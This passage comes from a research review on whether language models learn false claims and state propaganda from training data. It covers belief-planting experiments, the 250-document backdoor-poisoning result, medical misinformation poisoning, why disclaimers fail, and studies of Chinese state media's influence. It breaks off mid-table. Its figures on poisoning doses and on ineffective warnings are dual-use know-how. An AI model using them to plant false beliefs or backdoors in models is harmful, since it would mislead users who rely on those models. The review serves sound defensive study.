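The probes gave a more mixed result. Ordinary truth probes classified most of the planted claims as true. The researchers then planted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and trained probes specifically to pick out the false ones. These probes detected most of the false claims, but missed every one about events after the cutoff and three of the five about earlier events. The probes may have responded to the style of the training documents, which used words expressing surprise far more often than ordinary web text, so the model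 may still have absorbed the claims the probes detected.

A claim's plausibility before training predicted much of the outcome. The more probability the original model gave to the false option in a multiple-choice question, the better the training worked on most measures. This suggests that a model's existing knowledge offers some protection against false claims, but the least against those that fit that knowledge. The laboratories claim is closest to the group of misreported events, because it contradicts published reports but no basic fact about the world. Such claims took hold well in these experiments.

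Models gave up claims from a prompt more easily than claims they had been trained on. When Slocum and colleagues used a system prompt to persuade the original model of a claim, it used the claim in its work but often abandoned it when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained models to accept facts listed in the prompt, and found that these models also yielded to pushback more than models trained on 10,000 documents about a single claim. If the same is true of retrieved pages, a falsehood learned in training would be harder for a user to correct than one from a search result.

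### When the direct answer is a poor guide

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, found much less depth. They trained eight models, with 0.5 to 48 billion parameters, on short false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", using 1,000 statements for each false capital. They also trained a matched copy of each model on the true versions. When completing sentences about the capitals, the models trained on falsehoods gave the false capital a higher probability than the true one in 95.8 to 100 per cent of cases.

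The researchers then used the same models in a guessing game. A fixed rule picked a country's capital from eight cities based on the model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital was one of four named cities. Training on false claims raised the share of games that ended with the false capital by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from 1.1 to 2.8 per cent.

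Part of the gap comes from the game's design, because the rule can correct for one wrong answer. But the gap also appeared on single questions. When a question separated the true capital from the false one, the smallest model favoured the answer that fit the false capital 42.4 per cent of the time, compared with 27 to 29 per cent for models with truthful training.

The training texts probably explain much of the difference between Tian and Rizoiu's results and those of Slocum and colleagues. Tian and Rizoiu repeated bare statements that contradict very familiar facts. Slocum and colleagues used varied documents that described the claim's background and consequences, and they found that variety mattered most when they tested the claim indirectly. Propaganda about the laboratories is more like those documents, since it includes names, motives and supposed evidence.

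Correct answers in direct comparisons can also be misleading. Tian and Rizoiu gave some of their models further training on the true capitals. In one version of the experiment, where false statements had replaced the true ones, this extra training restored the true capital in at least 96.4 per cent of direct comparisons. But the rule still picked the right city in only 10.8 per cent of games, slightly below the 12.5 per cent expected from guessing. Models without the false training scored 88.4 per cent after the same extra training.

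In another version, the training text included the false statements alongside the true ones, which is closer to what a web crawl contains. The corrected models still won 82.7 per cent of games, with no consistent disadvantage compared with models that had never seen the falsehoods. Lasting damage is possible, but it may depend on the true version having disappeared from the training text.

### Do warnings and corrections protect a model?

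Marking a claim as false in training text may not protect a model from believing it. Slocum and colleagues tested a simple form of marking by putting a notice at the top of every training document that the text was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version of the notice also listed which parts were untrue.

Both notices weakened the models' belief in the most absurd claims but had little or no effect on their belief in the others. When asked directly, the models could tell from the notice that the documents were untrustworthy, but this made little difference to what they learned from the same documents in training.

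A likely explanation is that the notice takes up only a few dozen tokens, while the hundreds of tokens after it present the claim as fact, and the model learns to predict those too. The model could in principle learn to produce the claim only after such a notice, but nothing in the training penalises it for producing the claim elsewhere.

One setup did prevent the model from adopting the false claims. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on example chats in which the system prompt stated that a set of facts was false and told the assistant to pretend they were true. When they later removed that prompt, the model answered normally. It had apparently learned to give the false answers only as part of a role. The same approach worked only partly when they trained on documents instead of chats.

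These results suggest that a disclaimer placed above a propaganda article in an online archive may do little to stop a model trained on the crawled page from learning the article's claims. The same may apply to a fact-check that reproduces a rumour at length and adds a brief verdict.

Most of the text in a good debunking article, by contrast, gives the true account. Tian and Rizoiu compared false and corrected text directly, using Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Police in New South Wales had taken legal action against 183 people over various fire offences, and had charged 24 of them over fires allegedly lit on purpose. The posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson.

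The researchers further trained a Qwen3.5 model on the false posts, corrected versions or neutral text. They repeated each kind of training three times and gave every resulting model 12 requests, such as to summarise the fires or write a public briefing.

| Training text | Answers asserting arrests for arson |
|---|---|
| False posts | 15 of 36 |
| Corrected posts | 3 of 36 |
| Neutral text | 1 of 36 |

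Ten of the 12 requests never mentioned arson, and they produced 13 of the 15 false answers. The three models trained on the false posts gave 5, 2 and 8 false answers out of 12, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But neither kind of comparison text produced more than one false answer in any model, so accurate text on the same subject did little to spread the rumour. The experiment could not show whether corrections cancel out false posts, because no model was trained on both.

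Correcting only part of a false claim can fail. In a follow-up, Tian and Rizoiu varied the number and the wording separately. With the correct number, 24, but the words "arrests for arson", 58.3 per cent of the models' answers asserted arson arrests. None did with the inflated number, 183, and wording about charges. By analogy, if an article corrected the number of American-funded laboratories in Ukraine but still called them weapons laboratories, a model could learn the false part of the story from it.

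The follow-up also matters for scoring. Only seven of the 15 false answers in the main test gave the original figure of 183, and others gave numbers such as 13 or 133. A program that searched for 183 would have missed more than half of the false answers.

### What the 250-document result measured

People who worry about LLM grooming often cite a finding that 250 documents are enough to corrupt a model of any size. The finding comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) and concerns a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. Here, the trigger made the model produce gibberish.

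The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 planted documents, but not with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training tokens, which suggests that the number of planted documents can matter more than their share of the training text.

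Planting 250 articles may not be enough to make a model repeat a public falsehood. Ordinary text contains almost nothing about what should follow a rare trigger phrase, so it doesn't contradict documents planted to teach a response to one. But accurate documents about Ukraine do contradict a false claim on the subject, and the claim would also have to affect answers to ordinary questions that contain no trigger.

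Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 or 40,000 documents per false claim, and the models typically began to favour the claim somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. The training run was short, and about half the documents presupposed the claim.

The figure of 250 isn't a general threshold for backdoors either. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), 250 documents failed to produce a more complex triggered behaviour in models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and the success rate after post-training was zero. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoor would survive realistic post-training, but they found that continued training on clean text slowly weakened a similar one.

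### From small experiments to frontier models

The experiments used very different doses. The table compares them, with token counts calculated from the figures in the papers.

| Experiment | Planted text per claim, preference or trigger | Planted share of all text in the training run |
|---|---|---|
| Churina and colleagues | About 24,000 to 240,000 tokens | 10 to 100% |
| Graf and colleagues, largest model | About 520,000 to 52 million tokens | 0.001 to 0.1% |
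| Slocum and colleagues, main runs | About 20 million tokens | About half |
| Tian and Rizoiu, false bushfire posts | About 4,500 tokens | 1.76% |
| Souly and colleagues, largest model | About 420,000 tokens | 0.00016% |

The bushfire posts had a marked effect with by far the least text. They came in a short training run after pretraining, with little other text to dilute them. Even at their lowest dose, Graf and colleagues mixed over 100 times as much slanted text into the largest model's pretraining, but they could barely detect its effect after fine-tuning. The two studies measured different things, but the contrast suggests that timing and concentration matter as well as quantity. A developer that updates a model on a small batch of recent news may therefore face a greater risk from false articles than one that mixes the same articles into a full pretraining run.

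It is unclear whether the number of false documents or their share of the text matters more for a public falsehood. If the share matters, large training runs offer a lot of protection. At the lowest share Graf and colleagues tested, the pretraining text of the smaller Olmo 3 model would contain about 59 million tokens promoting a single claim. By comparison, the Pravda network's English site supplied about 0.002 per cent of the pages in a monthly crawl before filtering, across all its stories. If the number matters, as it did for backdoors, large runs offer less protection.

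The evidence for harm at low shares covers medical claims as well as brands. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) found that replacing 0.001 per cent of the tokens in the Pile with medical misinformation was enough to produce harmful models. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to a false claim in pretraining, although many specialised medical claims probably face fewer rebuttals online than the laboratories story does.

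Larger models don't seem to resist planted claims better. Slocum and colleagues planted six claims in models with 1 to 72 billion parameters and found that larger models accepted them at least as readily as smaller ones. In OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, the method worked best on the largest model. But the researchers usually planted the claims after post-training, so no later training could have removed them. In the experiment by Graf and colleagues, fine-tuning came last and removed a larger share of the effect in the bigger models. Those models had at most 1.3 billion parameters, and commercial developers use far more post-training, so the trend may not continue.

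Later training on unrelated text does not reliably remove a falsehood. When Tian and Rizoiu continued training some of their models on text that left out the affected countries, the models gave the false capital on 146 of 165 prompts, up from 121. In the bushfire experiment, the number of replies giving the exact figure of 183 fell from 22 of 48 to 3 of 48, but the models still gave numbers that were far too high.

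The experiments in the table also leave out a central feature of the laboratories claim, which is that thousands of articles repeat it while others argue against it. Churina and colleagues mixed false statements with true ones, but the true ones did not mention the falsehoods or explain why they were wrong.

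## Why would training on contradictory text favour the true version?

When Churina and colleagues trained models on a mixture of right and wrong statements, the models usually favoured the more common version. Web text is also a mixture, and pretraining doesn't mark which version is true. If a base model trained on unfiltered text, with no post-training, still leans towards the true version of a disputed claim, something in the text itself must favour that version.

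Researchers have proposed several explanations. True statements may be more common than false ones. Errors may differ from one another while correct accounts agree. False statements may be concentrated in documents that a model can learn to recognise, and reliable text may have a recognisable style. All of these could operate at once, but even together they would not favour the true version in every case.

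### Frequency and scattered errors

A base model roughly reproduces the proportions in its training text. Suppose 40 per cent of the relevant text asserts the laboratories claim and 60 per cent denies it. A model that matched those proportions would repeat the claim in 40 per cent of its answers at a temperature of 1, where it picks tokens in proportion to their probabilities. At a temperature of 0, where it always picks the most probable answer, it would deny the claim every time. At that setting, a small majority of true text is enough for the model to give the true version consistently, but a small majority of false text would make it repeat the falsehood just as consistently.

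The true version can also be the most common one without having a majority. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 writers describing a fictional world. Each writer had 20 per cent of the facts right and made errors independently of the others. GPT-2, further trained on their paragraphs, answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly at a temperature of 0, but at a temperature of 1 its accuracy stayed close to that of the writers. On a typical question, about 20 writers gave the right answer and the other 80 were spread over many wrong ones, so few wrong answers were as common as the right one. *Transcendence* (2024) describes the same effect, an implicit majority vote, in models trained on chess games.

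A majority vote among sources fails when most of them make the same mistake. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that real misconceptions are often shared, and show that a model can still be more accurate than its sources if writers write mostly about subjects they know. This doesn't help much with propaganda, because the outlets that write most about the laboratories include the ones promoting the claim.

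### Each problem solved once rightly and once wrongly

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small transformers from scratch on mathematics to test whether training favours the truth when the true and false versions are equally common. The paper first appeared in March 2026, and Krestnikov withdrew several of its original conclusions in later revisions.

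The main corpus has 5,000 problems, each solved once correctly and once incorrectly. One problem is to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x, and the correct answer is 2x + 15. In the random-error version, the wrong solution contains an unpredictable mistake and might end in 2x + 11. In the consistent version, every wrong solution to a given type of problem follows the same false rule. If the rule is that a(b + c) equals ab + c, the wrong answer here is always 2x + 5.

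Krestnikov's measure compares the correct solution with every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(false) over all possible false solutions)

P is the probability the model gives to a whole solution after reading the problem. Correct and wrong solutions are equally common, so a model that only reproduces frequencies gives the correct solution a probability of exactly 0.500 and divides the rest among the wrong ones, however many there are.

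The usual pairwise score, which compares the correct answer with a single wrong one, lacks this property. Suppose an error can take ten forms and the model can't predict which. If it has no preference for truth, it gives the correct answer a probability of 50 per cent and each wrong answer 5 per cent. The correct answer wins every comparison by 50 to 5, for a perfect pairwise score, although half of the answers sampled from this model would be wrong. The correct answer's share, counting all ten wrong answers, is 50 / (50 + 10 × 5), or 0.5. If the error can take only one form, the comparison is 50 to 50 and the two measures agree.

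The table gives both measures for random errors, and the share for consistent ones, in per cent.

| Parameters | Random errors: pairwise score | Random errors: share | Consistent rule: share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7 | 18.6 | 43.5 |
| 12 million | 84.1 | 31.6 | 45.8 |
| 26 million | 89.2 | 44.1 | 46.4 |
| 86 million | 87.4 | 59.0 | 48.8 |

When the errors were random, the largest model gave the correct solution 59.0 per cent of the probability, which is 9 points above chance. Its pairwise score was 37 points above chance. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, no model preferred the correct solution. The probabilities given to correct solutions were then slightly below 50 per cent because the false solutions were about half a token shorter on average, and shorter text tends to receive more probability. Among solutions of equal length, they ranged from 46.7 to 49.3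 per cent.

Small models give some probability to wrong answers that never appeared in training, so their very low shares don't mean that they preferred errors. On a related corpus with no errors, where the share should have been 100 per cent, the smallest model scored 64.1 and the largest 99.7. This effect could therefore hide a modest preference for truth in the small models.

When trained on a second corpus, built differently, models with 12 million parameters or more favoured the true version, and the 86-million-parameter model did so 59.4 per cent of the time. On new problems, models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters favoured the correct solution 54.5 to 56.8 per cent of the time when the alternative contained random errors, and 49.3 to 50.7 per cent of the time when its errors followed a consistent rule. The advantage did not grow with size over that range, though these models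 were trained only briefly.

Even when random errors outnumbered correct solutions, the model favoured the correct ones more than their frequency would predict. With four different errors for every correct solution, a model that matched frequencies would give the correct solution a share of 20 per cent, but the 86-million-parameter model gave it 36.1 per cent. A consistent error, by contrast, had more influence as it became more common. The smallest model preferred it in 72 per cent of comparisons when it made up 60 per cent of the solutions, and in 90 per cent when it made up 80 per cent. The pairwise score is a fair measure here because there is only one false version.

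Krestnikov also had the models write solutions at a temperature of 0. At 86 million parameters, those trained with random errors solved 52.8 per cent of the test problems, and those trained with consistent errors solved 35.5 per cent. The scattering of random errors may account for part of this gap, since it can make the right answer the most likely one without raising its probability. This effect distorts a measurement of preference for truth, though it helps a user who wants a right answer.

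### Why the compression explanation was withdrawn

The paper's title refers to a theory about why a model might favour the true version. A model that predicts text well could also be used to compress it, because predictable text takes fewer bits to store. One short set of rules generates all the correct solutions, whereas each random error has to be stored separately. A consistent false rule takes as few bits to store as the true one, so on this theory the model should not favour the true rule over it.

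The theory fits the main contrast, but it also implies that more complicated false systems should lose more. The first version of Krestnikov's paper reported an experiment that seemed to confirm this. The experiment drew wrong solutions from a growing number of false rules, and the pairwise score rose from 47 to 79 per cent when the number of rules went from one to two. However, the share on the same models barely changed, from 47.9 to 47.8.

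In another experiment, a single false rule added a constant from a table, so the rule took more information to store when the table was longer. At 86 million parameters, the correct answer's share rose from 55.6 to 71.8 per cent as the table grew when compared only with the wrong answer in the corpus, but fell from 55.6 to 51.3 per cent when compared with every wrong answer the rule could have given. Both apparent successes arose because probability was divided among several wrong answers. Krestnikov now treats compression as a motivation for the work and no longer as a demonstrated mechanism.

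A later control experiment by Krestnikov suggests that the predictability of the wrong answers matters. Krestnikov kept the set of possible wrong answers fixed and varied how they were selected for the corpus. In a model with 474 million parameters, the share of correct answers was 54.9 per cent when the selection was random and 43.4 per cent when it depended on a visible digit in the problem. But the model may only have become less sure of its arithmetic, because the correct answer still beat the selected wrong one by about 65 to 35.

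One result contradicts the idea that models never favour the truth over a consistent falsehood. The rule in the earlier experiment had only one constant in its table, which made it a single consistent falsehood, yet the correct share was above 50 per cent at every model size. That rule made only the first multiplication wrong and left the rest of the working correct, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation for the difference.

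Links to other facts may also help a model favour the true version. When Krestnikov added checks that tied the corrupted problems to other areas of mathematics, the pairwise score against a consistent error rose from 51.4 to 60.5 per cent at 86 million parameters and from 47.2 to 70.9 per cent in the smallest model. The share was not measured, so the size of the effect is uncertain. If the effect carries over to ordinary text, a false account of the laboratories would do worse in a model that has also learned who owns them, who inspects them and what they publish.

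### False statements that cluster

Nothing in these mathematical corpora marks a solution as coming from an unreliable source. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, assume that false statements tend to appear near other false statements. For example, a claim that the Earth is flat is more likely to follow a claim that the moon landing was a hoax. A model that detects the first falsehood can predict the second one better, so ordinary training favours tracking truth.

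Their evidence from real text comes from 2,913 news articles in which annotators labelled every mention of an event. About 2.09 per cent of the mentions they used were "certain-false". Two mentions from the same article were both certain-false 0.09 per cent of the time, about twice the 0.044 per cent expected by chance. If one mention is certain-false, the chance that another in the same article is too rises from about 2 to about 4 per cent.

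These figures support the idea only weakly. In the annotators' labelling scheme, "certain-false" means that the text presents an event as not having happened. An accurate report that police made no arrests and found no weapons would contain two such mentions. The figures may therefore show that denials cluster, as one would also expect in fact-checks.

The toy model is more convincing as a demonstration of what training can do. Each training example names a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, such as a country and its capital followed by a person and their nationality. With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. Knowing which kind of example it is reading lowers the model's average prediction error on the second attribute by

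H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits. This is the saving when there are very many possible attributes. It is 1 bit if half the examples are false but only 0.08 bits if 1 per cent are.

Even that small benefit was enough for a one-layer transformer to learn to tell true examples from false ones when 1 per cent were false. The model memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches of training, but kept predicting the correct second attribute even after a false first one. A signal separating true from false examples appeared in its activations only after about 7,500 batches. At about the same time, the model became less confident of the correct attribute in false examples.

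The model produces the signal by retrieving the attribute it has memorised for the first subject and comparing it with the one in the text. If the two match, they largely cancel. A later step that rescales the activations then amplifies what remains, which sharpens the next prediction. If they differ, they don't cancel, and the prediction stays flatter. A fully trained model of this kind never developed the signal when every training example was true.

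Real models behave in a way that fits this account. Ravfogel and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B sentences about which languages people speak. The correct answer was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. If training ties a falsehood to the kind of document it came from, a base model may repeat the falsehood when continuing such a document and still answer plain questions correctly.

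In the toy model, however, "true" means the attribute that appears most often with a subject. The signal comes after memorisation and depends on it. If most of what a model has read about an obscure event is false, the same mechanism would mark the false version as true and a lone correction as false.

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, make a related proposal about groups of writers. They trained small models on arithmetic from several simulated writers. Each operator had one true and one false meaning. When some writers were truthful about every operator, the model extended a new writer's truthfulness to an operator it had not seen that writer use. It didn't do this reliably when each writer was truthful about different operators. A model may therefore need training text in which the same sources are right about many things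 before it can use the source as a guide to what is true.

They also fine-tuned the assistant Alpaca on true answers to some TruthfulQA questions. Its truthfulness on the other questions, which shared no facts with the training examples, rose from 39 to 74 per cent. They argue that Alpaca already had a general representation of truthful writers that the fine-tuning brought out. But they point out that "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, so Alpaca may have learned to deny things. On a separate set of misconceptions the gain was only 5 points, well within the margin of error.

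### The style of reliable text

A model could also use style as a guide to reliability. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on biographies of 1,000 invented people. Each person had two conflicting sets of details, which appeared equally often but in different styles. The model gave the newspaper version more probability than the novel version in 63.9 per cent of test statements, and more than the social media version in 60.7 per cent. It favoured details from correctly spelled text over those from poorly spelled text in 59.5 per cent. In the comparison between newspapers and novels, the figure was 80.1 per cent for birth dates but 55.0 per cent for employers.

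The model's preference for the newspaper versions over the novel versions depended on which style the rest of the data supported. When extra text in a neutral style agreed with both equally often, the preference disappeared. When that text agreed with the novels nine times out of ten, the model came to prefer the novels. Li and colleagues conclude that models learn to favour features of text that tends to agree with other text. They tested this only by fine-tuning on invented facts, so it remains a hypothesis about how the preference arises in pretraining.

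A model can also learn from training that a particular source is reliable. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) marked statements with one of two meaningless tags. Other training text always agreed with statements under one tag and contradicted those under the other. When the model was then trained on new statements, it absorbed more from those under the tag that had been reliable. The effect was small and first became noticeable in models with about 1 billion parameters. In one test, the model absorbed statements under a completely new tag even better, which the researchers could not explain.

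Such preferences would protect a model against crude spam more than against state media. RT, for example, writes in newspaper style and spells correctly, and much of its routine news agrees with other outlets. Repetition may also matter more than the source's credibility. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) found that 13 open models preferred government and newspaper sources to social media when documents in the prompt disagreed, but that repeating the less credible information reversed the preference. Training may not work the same way.

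### What is true and what sounds true

Most true statements also sound true, so a model can often judge claims correctly by learning only what is plausible. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (September 2026) separated truth from plausibility in versions of OLMo 3 and Apertus saved during pretraining. Each prompt began with obviously true or false claims, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan", each with the right verdict. The model then judged claims on which plausibility misleads, such as the true claim that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there and the false claim that frogs are reptiles.

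The models switched back and forth between judging such claims correctly and going by how they sounded, rather than improving steadily. These switches can be abrupt. In a related test, the prompt gave arithmetic examples whose answers ran 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a new problem. OLMo 3 32B solved the new problem correctly 81 per cent of the time after 2.17 trillion tokens of training. After 2.19 trillion it never did, continuing the sequence instead, and after 2.21 trillion it was back to 81.7 per cent. Scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable throughout.

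Wen and colleagues suspect that general and shallow methods compete for limited capacity in the model, and that the text in each stretch of training determines which prevails. Larger models reasoned correctly more often but still switched between methods on harder tasks. The prompts may exaggerate this switching on questions of truth, because their examples fit both "say what is true" and "say what sounds true", so a plain question might produce steadier answers.

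Two versions of one model can therefore differ because of when the developer saved them, so it is worth testing several where intermediate versions are public. The same effect is another reason to pair each false claim with a true one that sounds just as unlikely.

### A falsehood repeated in one form

A coordinated campaign that repeats one story consistently resembles the condition in which Krestnikov mostly found no preference for the truth. The Pravda network's bulk translations are closer to a consistent false rule than to random slips. Variation in the details may not do much to help a model favour the truth. If different articles name different towns or diseases, a model may learn none of these details but still learn the claim the articles share, that the laboratories made weapons.

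The form of the question matters for the same reason. A question about which town a laboratory was in has many wrong answers, and errors scattered among them may cancel out. But if the question is whether the United States ran weapons laboratories in Ukraine, the only wrong answer is yes, and every version of the false story supports it. Resistance then has to come from the number of rebuttals, from recognisable sources or from conflicts with other facts.

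The evidence for this comparison is limited, because the largest of Krestnikov's models had 3.08 billion parameters and nearly all the results concern mathematics. The closest test on ordinary text used Wikipedia paragraphs in which one set of names consistently replaced another, so that "France" always became "Japan". Models trained on equal amounts of original and altered text preferred the original in only 46 to 49 per cent of comparisons. But the altered paragraphs differed in length from the originals and carried no signs of an unreliable source.

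Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models. Those models have learned a lot about Ukraine, public health laboratories and Russian state media, any of which could help them reject the story. The small models had no comparable knowledge, so their failure to reject a consistent falsehood may overstate the risk for larger ones.

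## How far can a model's answers reveal a cause in its training?

Researchers can choose what a small model learns, but outsiders can't do that with ChatGPT or Claude. They can collect as many answers as they like, but can only try to infer the training from them. In the fullest attempt so far, *State media control influences large language models* (Nature, May 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues argue that governments with tight control of the press already influence commercial models, because the models learn from text that those governments have shaped. They base this on six studies, five about China and one about 37 other countries.

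### Six studies of state media

The argument would fail if developers' filters kept state media out of training data. To check, Waight and colleagues gathered 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier work had traced to scripts from the Chinese central government. They added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of President Xi Jinping. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a cleaned public dataset made from Common Crawl, for documents that shared long runs of words with these articles. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent, matched. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the share ranged from 3.28 to 23.98 per cent.

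The researchers calculated that the 1.64 per cent of documents matching state media text was about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because they counted Wikipedia pages by web address but counted copies of state media text wherever they appeared. When they matched Wikipedia by its text too, the ratio fell to about 12. Only about 12 per cent of the documents matching state media text came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still keep most of the text.

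The corpus study shows that some state media remains after cleaning and deduplication. It does not show whether any company trained on this text, or what a model would learn from it.

To find out whether commercial models had seen such text, the researchers picked the 1,000 phrases of 20 words that best distinguished state media from other Chinese web text. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and counted the phrase as memorised if the model wrote nearly the same ending. The GPT and Claude models had memorised between 3 and almost 10 per cent of these phrases, which was at least as high as their share for common phrases from the rest of the web.

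Official slogans are formulaic, so the models might have guessed the endings. Waight and colleagues checked this by measuring how much the endings varied in CulturaX after the same opening words. The median entropy, a measure of that variety, was 0.836 for the state media phrases and 0.002 for the others. The state media phrases were therefore harder to guess, which makes guessing an unlikely explanation. But a model could have picked up the phrases from ordinary sites that repeat official wording, and a model that can recite a slogan may still describe the government critically.

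The third study is an experiment on training. The researchers continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model that had seen very little Chinese, on up to 64,000 documents of one of three kinds:

- news that the government had scripted
- other news from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted articles by broad topic, year and length
- general Chinese web text, with matches to state media removed

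The researchers gave every version the same post-training in English and asked each one 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to China than the answer of a model without the extra Chinese text. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the answer was more favourable almost 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent expected if nothing had changed. All three kinds of text had some effect, but scripted news had the largest. After 64,000 documents, the version trained on scripted news answered that China was a democratic country and not an autocracy, while the version trained on general web text answered that it was an autocratic state.

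This design rules out the possibility that any Chinese text, or any news about similar events, would have had the same effect. It can't show that the effect is as large in a commercial model. Llama 2 was trained on the articles last, when text has the most influence, and its post-training was small and almost entirely in English. When the researchers translated the post-training examples into Chinese, the effect shrank. Commercial developers use far more post-training, in many languages, so the effect may be even smaller in their models.

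If training on state media makes a model more favourable mainly in the language of that media, commercial models should answer differently in Chinese and English. In the fourth study, Waight and colleagues put the same political questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages. They translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare each pair without knowing which prompt had produced which answer. On questions about China, the assistants judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3 per cent of the time. The figure for other questions was 52.8 per cent, so GPT-3.5 was not simply more positive about everything in Chinese.

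GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus showed a larger gap than the smaller models GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet when language models were the judges. Several models also gave more favorable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese. Friendly coverage of allies in Chinese state media could explain this, but so could the attitudes of ordinary Chinese writers.

The researchers chose the language of each prompt, so this study supports the causal claim that asking in Chinese makes the answers more favourable to China. The reason remains uncertain. Private citizens may write more warmly about their own country than foreigners do, censors may have deleted critical text, and developers may have used different post-training examples in each language.

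The fifth study repeated the comparison with questions that real people had asked. It used 822 prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites, all mentioning Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. Every commercial model was again more favourable in Chinese. The researchers' own wording therefore does not explain the gap, but this result does not rule out any other explanation.

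The sixth study tests whether China is a special case. It covers 37 countries, each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of its national language. When a country's press was less free, GPT and Claude models tended to describe the country more favourably in its own language than in English. Questions about the United States and China, asked in the same languages, generally didn't show this pattern, which is evidence that it doesn't come from some languages being more positive overall. However, countries with a free press also tend to differ from the others in wealth and in how much text they put online, and only six of the 37 are in the category with the least press freedom.

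### How strong is the combined case?

Waight and colleagues write that "no single piece of evidence is decisive on its own" and that state control of the media best explains all six results together. Relying on combined evidence is reasonable when the decisive experiment isn't feasible. Each study addresses a weakness in another, and they have repeated the memorisation test and the language comparisons with newer models.

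Only one study changes a model's training, and it uses a small open model. The studies of commercial products find the gap between languages that we would expect if state media in the training data made models more favourable. This makes the explanation more probable, but the gap would also appear if the other explanations were true. There is strong evidence that state media reaches training data and can make a model more favourable, and good evidence that it contributes to the gap in commercial models, but nobody knows how much of the 75.3 per cent it accounts for.

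All these comparisons also measure favourable tone. A chatbot can praise a government without saying anything false, and it can repeat a false claim in a neutral tone. For example, it might describe the Russian government more favourably in Russian than in English but deny the laboratories claim in both. The scores are also relative, so a slightly more favourable answer counts as much as a far more favourable one. The six studies support the idea that state media can influence a model through training, but they don't report how often a model repeats a false claim.

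### Evidence that points to different stages of training

Other research attributes political preferences to post-training. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared the base and post-trained versions of seven open models. They described disputes between two countries to the models, such as the shooting down of a military aircraft, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. They also swapped the countries' roles and asked the opposite question, then kept the 31 of 79 scenarios in which the answers usually reversed as they should.

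The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15 on a log-odds scale where zero is neutral towards China. The post-trained version scored +2.91, which means odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. Post-training moved all three Western models away from China and three of the four Chinese models towards it. With only seven models, a split at least this lopsided would occur by chance 12.5 per cent of the time.

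The two versions of Qwen share a lineage, so the change in answers must come from post-training or the prompt format. The base model may still have had a preference that didn't show in a multiple-choice test. Mistral's base model, for example, assigned only 0.04 per cent of its probability to the two answer letters in English. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that post-training may have created the preferences or made existing ones visible in their test.

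Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, found evidence to the contrary. They sampled training documents from three model families with open data and estimated how strongly the documents supported or opposed eight policies, such as a larger welfare state. They compared these stances with the models' own. The average correlation was 0.88, and for the base version of Olmo 3 it was already above 0.9.

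Ceron and colleagues describe this as an association and make no causal claim. In their figures, the pretraining datasets correlate with one another at 0.96 on average. If a model's stances correlate at 0.92 with its own training data, and that data correlates at 0.96 with another developer's, then the stances must correlate with the other developer's data at 0.77 or more, even if the model never trained on that data. A high correlation is therefore weak evidence that a model got its stances from one dataset in particular.

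The two studies can both be right, since one concerns disputes between countries and the other domestic policy. It could also be that pretraining sets the direction of a preference and post-training strengthens it. In Olmo 3, the direction was the same at every stage, and the examples in the first stage of post-training expressed a stronger stance than the pretraining text on five of the eight policies.

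### Seven explanations for one score

Different training histories can produce the same answers, so similar answers are poor evidence of similar training. Some behaviour may be common to most language models. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) examined three architectures across 1,314 checkpoints. It found that all the models tested, despite their different designs and training data, passed through similar phases, in which their predictions followed the statistics of longer and longer runs of words.

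Suppose a model rejects 95 per cent of a set of well-known falsehoods with search off. At least seven explanations could fit.

| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
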